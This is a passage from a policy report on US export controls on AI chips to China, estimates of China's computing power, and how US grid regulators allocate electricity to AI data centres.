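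The H200 is a much larger concession, because its TPP is the same as the H100's and more than six times the H20's. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China, with the U.S. government taking 25%. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits admit the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude Blackwell. The memory limit is a sensible addition, because the H20 showed how much a threshold based on arithmetic performance alone can miss.

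An exporter has to satisfy several conditions before officials will consider an application on its merits:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed 50% of the number shipped to American customers.
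- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter lists remote users with headquarters in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States tests samples from each shipment there.

The 50% condition is a relative cap. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send China up to 300,000, and more as American sales grew. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the ratio applies to each product separately, and it doesn't specify how many chips would be too many for safety or military balance.

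Under the new policy, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s in a data centre in China, but faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to own the same chips in Malaysia. It could rent them there without a licence.

### The November 2026 rule

Renting was outside the controls because of an old legal opinion. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose of the new rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

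The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the licence. Officials will decide applications case by case. The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, because it regulates the chips rather than treating the rental as an export. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, and BIS is taking comments while it is in force.

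"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is a low threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 ≈ 300 Blackwell chips

Three hundred Blackwell chips draw about 0.6 MW and, at 40% utilisation, would perform about 1.6×10²⁴ 8-bit operations in 30 days. A one-gigawatt site full of Rubin chips would perform over 4,000 times as many. A rental of 300 chips is too small to train a frontier model but large enough for useful experiments. The limit applies to each site or linked group, so a Chinese developer could perhaps rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators. Chips scattered this way are poorly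 suited to one large training run, but they can run many separate experiments or agents. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate their Chinese customers' compute from everyone else's, and it expects industry to comment on how sites are added up.

The new licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. BIS considers these a lesser threat, but the chips that run them can also train a language model, so someone will have to check how the chips are used. The requirement also applies only to foreign data centres. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so a Chinese company that rents one there appears to fall outside the requirement.

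The rule's other main change is a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier files reports. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) says these reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption covers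 only this destination requirement, so the data-centre licence still applies if the American company rents those chips to a Chinese developer above the threshold.

Unlike the Diffusion rule, these measures set no quota. BIS can approve any number of chips for the five countries, or none. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, or to lower their status in the U.S. export control system.

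The foundry provisions cover chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. Because a designer can use a front company and lie to a factory about what a chip is for, chip factories and packaging companies have had to presume since January 2025 that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) notice lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which rely on an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or an authorised designer that meets set criteria. The November rule leaves fewer routes for designers in countries that face a licence requirement for AI chips. This matters because a Chinese designer without access to TSMC has to use China's own, less advanced factories.

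Data centres that already supplied significant compute to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way have a 30-day grace period. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may dispute whether they broke any rule.

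The November rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion rule, including its controls on exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made AI chips. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Megaspeed and the enforcement gap

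The timing of the new rule owes a good deal to Megaspeed, which American officials suspected of diverting chips to China as well as renting them to Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia.

Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. It also reports that Commerce delayed adding the company to the Entity List for months, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it listed. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November, a week after it announced the rule. This may explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of the drafting.

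The November rule addresses one of the two problems in the case, renting compute to Chinese customers, which had generally been legal. The other problem, smuggling chips into China, was already illegal, and BIS already had the power to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A new licence requirement does not help if BIS drops an investigation after a call from the supplier. The requirement also adds to the agency's work, since BIS now has to examine who owns the customers of data centres around the world.

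### Bills in Congress

Congress has several bills that would put parts of this system into statute, but none is law. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so it would no longer have to rely on regulating the chips. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The three bills that Amodei supports address other weaknesses.

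The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled AI chips with location verification and to tell BIS if they learn that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. This would help against smuggling but do little about remote access, since a chip in a Malaysian data centre has the same location whoever rents it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a response to the H200 decision, would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the administration to notify Congress before licensing sales to China and other adversaries. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. Blocking a sale would take a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so a determined president could usually still allow the sale. The bill's larger effect might be publicity, because Congress would hold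 a recorded vote on what would otherwise be a quiet change in review policy.

The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. The Netherlands and Japan still let their companies sell and service some equipment in China that American companies may not. The bill would press both governments to match the American controls by a deadline and, if they refused, would have the United States extend its jurisdiction over their companies. Of the three, it would do the most to restrict China's own chip production and put the most strain on the allies whose cooperation the controls depend on.

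All three bills were still pending in early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then, alone or as part of a larger one, will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control. The November rule stays in force in the meantime, but this administration or a later one could withdraw it as easily as BIS issued it.

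## How much computing power can Chinese developers still get?

Chinese developers can import chips that Washington licenses, buy smuggled ones, rent chips in other countries, or use chips made in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that these four sources gave China about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That was about an eighth of the world's compute, at a time when the leading chip designers had produced some 20 million H100-equivalents. Domestic chips and chips rented abroad made up most of China's total. Almost every figure for China's compute is an estimate, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies rarely name their Chinese customers.

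### Licensed imports

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the chip needed a licence, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H200 has arrived in smaller numbers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, announced in November that shipments had stopped and gave no reason. The sales were minor for Nvidia, which had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter without counting on any Chinese data-centre sales.

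Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. Many more chips stopped in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) puts the stock there at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, releasing that stock would add more than a fifth to ChinaTalk's total. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

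The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia or its partners may still own much of the stock, or the two sources may have overestimated its size.

Chinese companies want the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that by late October a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was roughly triple its level a year earlier. Beijing was holding back a large supply of chips while prices inside China rose sharply.

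### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the computing power physically in the country. Epoch AI examined both the exporting and receiving ends of the trade. For the exporting end, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators had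 detected about a quarter of the trade.

Epoch AI based one estimate on resale in China, multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export evidence. The two estimates agree fairly well, but each relies on a guess about unobserved trade. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and those imply very different totals.

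A higher estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that tracks where AI chips go. In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues estimated in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from the firm's own subscription database, so outsiders cannot check it.

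Some public evidence came in December, when *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compared customs records and found that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Importing the chips breaks American law but not Chinese law, so the buyer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The customs category also covers ordinary servers, but those arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of a server full of advanced AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and believe that even more chips reach China through the United States.

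Comparing these estimates requires converting gigawatts into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted 1.5 GW into "up to 1.5 million" chips. That assumes one kilowatt per chip, which is low once the rest of the server is included. At 2 kilowatts each, 1.5 GW runs 750,000 Blackwell chips, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the chips were all H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.5 GW would run 1.1 million of them. Epoch AI also cites two earlier estimates, one by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by ChinaTalk.

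| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | Range (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, converted from 1.5 GW | to November 2026 | 1.1–1.9 million | none given |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree less than the table suggests, because SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year. If the $11 billion was all spent on eight-chip Blackwell servers at $400,000 each, it bought 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that to Epoch AI's total gives 1.2 million, which is within the converted range. The stock of smuggled chips therefore seems likely to reach somewhat over a million H100-equivalents by late 2026, though the customs records do not identify any chips.

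The White House has not yet accepted that the most advanced chips got past export controls. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if the government confirms that they did. Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and was chief executive again by early December, told the Senate that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers, but conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

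### Rented chips abroad

Nobody has published a good count of the chips that Chinese developers rent in other countries. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025, the country held about 2 million. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million leaves about 800,000 abroad. The two totals have different dates and methods, so the real number could easily be half or twice that.

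Most of the reported cases are in Southeast Asia. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand at the hearing where Huang testified (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting chips has advantages over smuggling them for a developer, since rented chips come with maintenance and an ordinary contract, and renting was generally legal until November 2026.

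This source is now likely to shrink fastest. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver servers already on order there. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans. Existing operators have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the effect on Chinese developers may not be visible before then. Some demand could move to the United States, where Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres and use them from China.

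### Chips made in China

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others also design AI chips, so China's total is somewhat larger.

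One bottleneck is manufacturing yield, the fraction of chips that work. Defects land at random on a silicon wafer, so a large piece of silicon (a die) is more likely to catch one than a small piece. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two dies of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 mm² and depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. At an illustrative 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 14% of the larger dies would work, compared with 30% of the smaller ones, so the same wafers would produce about twice as much working silicon. But the 950 does only about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which was launched in 2022.

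Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC also has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which slows production and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity reached 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, up 10% in a year, but that figure includes all kinds of chips. In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis put capacity for the advanced processes at 45,000 full-size wafers a month, which would be about 9% of the total. SemiAnalysis also predicted that SMIC's capacity would soon stop limiting Huawei.

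High-bandwidth memory took its place as the bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026. The company's production this year shows how it has stretched the supply:

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply |
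| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips contain foreign memory. Half use no HBM, which makes them suitable for reading a user's prompt but slow at generating the answer, because generation moves much more data for each calculation.

Epoch AI uses a forecast in which CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even with that growth, Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it were limited to Chinese HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling ten times that much memory, at a cost of over $40 billion, would raise the share to 11%. In Epoch AI's most generous case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which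 is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

These figures compare the chips' specifications, and Nvidia's mature software probably makes the real gap wider. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

### What Beijing is doing

China's government has subsidised chipmaking for much longer than the United States has restricted AI chip exports. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The fund's third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume in 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and it has done much the same with the H200.

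Beijing's policy looks more like rationing than a ban. The leading internet companies got enough H200s to be useful, but not enough to replace their orders from Huawei and Cambricon. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao expect tighter American controls to push companies toward domestic chips too. Ma Jihua thinks a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch, and Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, argues that Huawei's and Cambricon's processors can already handle many inference tasks. None of them describes the domestic industry as equal to America's. Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck and expects the gap between the two countries' best models to last "for quite some time". Global Times rarely prints bad news about Chinese technology, so these admissions are more credible than its usual optimism.

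China's commerce ministry responded to the remote-access rule by accusing the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. China has stronger leverage in rare earths, metals used in the magnets of motors, disk drives and missiles. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it began requiring licences to export seven of these metals, and some foreign carmakers soon had to halt production lines. That October, days after BIS extended the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates, China added five more metals and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The October measures closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and Beijing singled out advanced chips and AI with potential military uses for individual review. In the trade deal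 that followed, each government suspended its autumn measure for a year, but China kept the April licence requirements.

*US imposes new chip sanctions aimed at China* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, an outlet hostile to both governments, reports that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted stricter controls because they feared China would cut rare-earth supplies. Rhodium Group also expects concern about retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to strict enforcement.

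### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group has estimated the compute gap in 2030 under two policy scenarios. It defines the gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the transactional scenario, Chinese developers rent from the large American cloud companies. In the strict enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress clamp down on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium thinks either policy would first require closing smuggling routes and ending unregulated rentals. It splits each scenario by how fast China can expand its own chip production.

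| Compute gap | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would double the U.S. lead over China in computing power in 2027, from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. If the American total is the same either way, about half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have that year must come through channels that Washington could close.

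With weak growth in Chinese chip production, strict enforcement cuts China's compute in 2030 from 20% of the American total to 6%. With strong growth, it cuts it from 33% to 20%. Enforcement removes about 14 percentage points in either case, and strong chip growth adds about as much under either policy. American policy and Chinese factories therefore matter about equally in this model, assuming the same American total throughout. Epoch AI's memory forecasts make weak growth look more likely, although Rhodium's strong growth is not impossible if CXMT and its smaller competitors meet their most ambitious targets.

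### Do sales keep China dependent?

Huang has argued for years that the United States should want Chinese developers to use American chips. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reasoning is that developers who build on Nvidia's hardware also write their software for it, which makes it harder to switch. If the controls force them onto Ascend chips, they help find and fix faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei earns the revenue that pays for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI thinks this feedback loop is real but still at an early stage.

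Patel and colleagues make a version of the argument for remote access. Renting Chinese developers chips in foreign data centres earns money for American companies, lets Washington monitor the developers, and preserves the power to cut them off. But they claim only that renting makes China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own chips, and they would prefer tighter controls on chipmaking machines. A government can sell a rival chips while denying it the machines to make them, so evidence against chip controls isn't necessarily evidence against equipment controls.

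Supporters of chip controls reply that Beijing chose self-reliance long before 2022 and will pursue it whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. The chips waiting in Hong Kong are good evidence for this, since a government willing to stay dependent would have let them in. Supporters also argue that Huawei is short of memory and working dies, not customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand cannot raise its output this year, and American sales add to China's computing power without displacing Huawei's chips. That argument is strong for the next year or two but weaker over a decade, because steady demand helps to justify new factories and improves the software.

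Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of how much the dispute matters. Suppose Huang is entirely right, and strict enforcement turns weak Chinese chip growth into strong growth. The U.S. advantage in computing power would then be 5 to 1 in 2030, the same as under a transactional policy with weak growth, and it would have been 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 7 to 1. So even on Huang's assumptions, controls would leave the United States no worse off in relative compute by 2030. The disadvantage would come later, when China had a much larger chip industry and Washington had no rented compute left to switch off.

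The halt in H200 shipments and the new remote-access rule should produce better evidence during 2027 on whether losing access to American chips speeds up Chinese self-reliance. If it does, CXMT should beat the HBM forecast of 55,000 wafers a month for that year, and Chinese developers should start completing large training runs on Ascend chips. If production is the limit, Huawei's order backlog and prices will rise while its output stays close to the forecast. Beijing could provide a clearer test by releasing the chips in Hong Kong. If customers then cancelled Ascend orders, that would support Huang's argument. If Huawei still sold everything it made, that would support the case for the controls. The data will be hard to interpret because Beijing can order companies to buy domestic chips and CXMT may expand for other reasons.

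China's dependence on American chips is valuable to Washington only if Washington can use it as leverage. Showing that it can requires a different kind of evidence, such as a Chinese concession made to keep access to the chips. The record so far is discouraging. Beijing has held back imports of both the H20 and the H200, and fear of losing rare earths has restrained American policy more visibly than fear of losing Nvidia's chips has restrained Chinese policy.

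## Who decides how much electricity AI data centres receive?

China's central government plans where the big data centres go, but no single body in the United States decides how much electricity data centres receive. American developers can buy far more chips than Chinese developers, who are short of them, but often wait years for a grid connection to run them. Some US rules help data centres connect sooner, and officials justify these partly by the race with China. Other rules make data centres wait, pay more or switch off first. These exist almost entirely to protect households from higher bills and prevent blackouts, and the race with China comes up mainly as a reason to reject them.

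### Who runs the American grid?

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency with five commissioners, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. Across much of the country, regional grid operators run the network under tariffs, which are terms of service that FERC must approve. The largest operator is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

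| Body | What it decides | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Rates and terms for transmission and wholesale power | Retail rates, or where companies build power plants |
| Energy Department | Temporary emergency orders, and proposals for FERC to consider | Which rules FERC adopts |
| Regional grid operators | Which plants run, how much capacity to buy, how to study new connections | Their own tariffs, without FERC's approval |
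| States | Retail rates and service, and the siting of power plants | Wholesale and transmission rates |

Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside the jurisdiction of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Southeast and much of the West have no regional grid operator, so individual utilities run the grid there.

This division limits even the president. In January 2026 the White House proposed that PJM hold an emergency auction to pay for new power plants. The trade association Advanced Energy United pointed out that PJM had not helped develop the plan and was not obliged to carry it out, and that any auction would need FERC's approval.

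### Rules that connect data centres sooner

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a draft proposal for connecting large electricity users faster. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which, according to the law firm White & Case, lets the secretary put a proposal before the commission but not dictate the result. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with six orders, one for each regional operator under its jurisdiction.

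FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), finds that PJM's tariff appears unjust or unreasonable because it lacks clear rules for large loads. It suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a high-voltage connection. PJM had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how it would fix it. The fixes had to cover how PJM studies applications, who pays for new transmission equipment, and what service PJM offers customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained.

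Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not change any tariff. They matter because FERC can write a replacement tariff if an operator's answer is inadequate. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would do so, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

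Rivalry appears most openly in decisions about electricity for data centres. In its press release, FERC called "speed to power" critical to "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", and the Department of Energy (2026) cited national security. Neither named China, but no other rival is close enough for the word "race" to mean much. However, the legal test FERC must apply is whether rates and terms are fair to customers, which has nothing to do with a race. Much of the PJM order concerns the risk that existing customers will pay for equipment that data centres need. FERC also left retail rates and the siting of power plants to the states. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, concluded that the commission stopped short of what the administration wanted.

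One of the reforms, "non-firm" service, mostly speeds up connection, although customers must agree to cuts when the grid is strained. Customers with "firm" service can draw their full demand at any time, so the operator may have to build new lines before connecting them. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in parts of the Great Plains, offers data centres a non-firm service that FERC approved in June, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*. FERC had already told PJM in December 2025 to offer similar options to data centres that share a site with a power plant, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

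Suppose a non-firm connection lets a data centre open a year earlier, and the operator then cuts its power for 100 hours a year:

computing time lost each year = 100 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1.1%

At that rate, the power cuts would take 88 years to add up to the year the data centre gained. The figures are illustrative, and a badly timed cut can disrupt a training run, but a developer in a hurry should nearly always accept the trade.

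The operators could ask for up to 90 extra days to answer, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, and the main filings arrived in mid-November. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, published in the trade magazine POWER, counted five responses by 19 November. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter, counted all six. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review. Each operator's proposal still needs FERC's approval.

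New England's filing shows how a non-firm service might work. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that the operator would start taking applications in June 2027, for a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit. It would cut non-firm users partly or fully when the wholesale price passed $250 per megawatt-hour. An AI company would rarely switch off at that price by choice. A gigawatt of electricity would cost it $250,000 an hour, while the servers and networking for a gigawatt of computing hardware cost $26 billion, or about $590,000 an hour if spread over five years. Because idle equipment costs more than the electricity, higher prices alone would do little to restrain AI, and the operator has to be able to order the cut.

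### Emergency powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders for electricity generation and connections in emergencies, including sudden increases in demand. The wording might also allow the secretary to order a utility to supply a particular data centre, but nobody has tested that.

The Trump administration has mainly used the power to keep old plants available. One order covers a unit of the Centralia power station in Washington state. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* notes that FERC has again rejected a proposal from the unit's owner for recovering the cost. On the day of FERC's June orders, the Energy Department announced that it was keeping coal plants open in Indiana, citing grid reliability and electricity costs. A Trump executive order of April 2025 named AI data centres as a cause of the surge in electricity demand, but these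 plants supply everyone on the grid.

During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used the same authority to the opposite effect. It authorised several grid operators, including the one in Texas, to have data centres and other large sites run their backup generators, which left more grid power for everyone else.

The Defense Production Act works further up the supply chain, by letting the president give priority to orders for equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. An AI data centre whose order had priority could get its equipment months or years ahead of a hospital or a factory. In January 2001 President Clinton used the act, together with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a Californian utility that was close to bankruptcy. A separate part of the act lets the government finance production, and President Biden invoked it in 2022 for transformers and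 other grid equipment. The act's best-known use on AI was in a 2023 executive order, in which Biden relied on it to require reports on very large training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Public records so far show no order under either law that gives AI data centres priority over other electricity users. A war over Taiwan could quickly lead to one.

### Rules that hold power back

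The PJM grid region is the most important test of whether American institutions will deny electricity to data centres. FERC's June order cites a forecast that peak demand there would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that growth. Two groups told FERC that the region might host as much as 70% of future American data-centre development.

PJM uses capacity auctions to pay power plants in advance to be available in a given year. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 auction, which covered the year from mid-2028. PJM bought 138,318 MW, 6,831 MW less than it needed for reliable service. The shortfall, nearly 5%, is about what six or seven sites the size of Abilene would draw. New and upgraded plants contributed only 525 MW. The price hit its cap of $325 per megawatt per day, compared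 with $29 for the year from mid-2024, and a simulation without the cap put it at about $555. Utilities pass these costs on to households, which has made data centres an election issue in places where few voters think about China's computing power.

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor sought the strictest response, asking FERC to rule that PJM should connect new data centres only "when they can be served reliably". OPSI's *Motion for Acceptance of Late-Filed Answer and Answer* (2025), a filing by the region's state regulators, quotes the request. Because the region had too little capacity, such a ruling would have come close to a cap on new data centres. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that FERC refused in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM was breaking any rule by connecting new data centres. FERC added that the problem was serious.

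PJM then made a milder proposal. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would have connected the data centres but required some to reduce their use early in a shortage, before PJM resorted to blackouts for other customers. From June 2027, this would have applied to any new site of 50 MW or more that did not bring enough generation of its own. A site with backup generators could have switched to those and kept computing. Under PJM's *Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026), existing sites would have faced the same treatment for any demand they added after the start date. PJM also planned to stop buying capacity for these users, starting with the 2029/30 auction, so that they would no longer push up everyone's prices.

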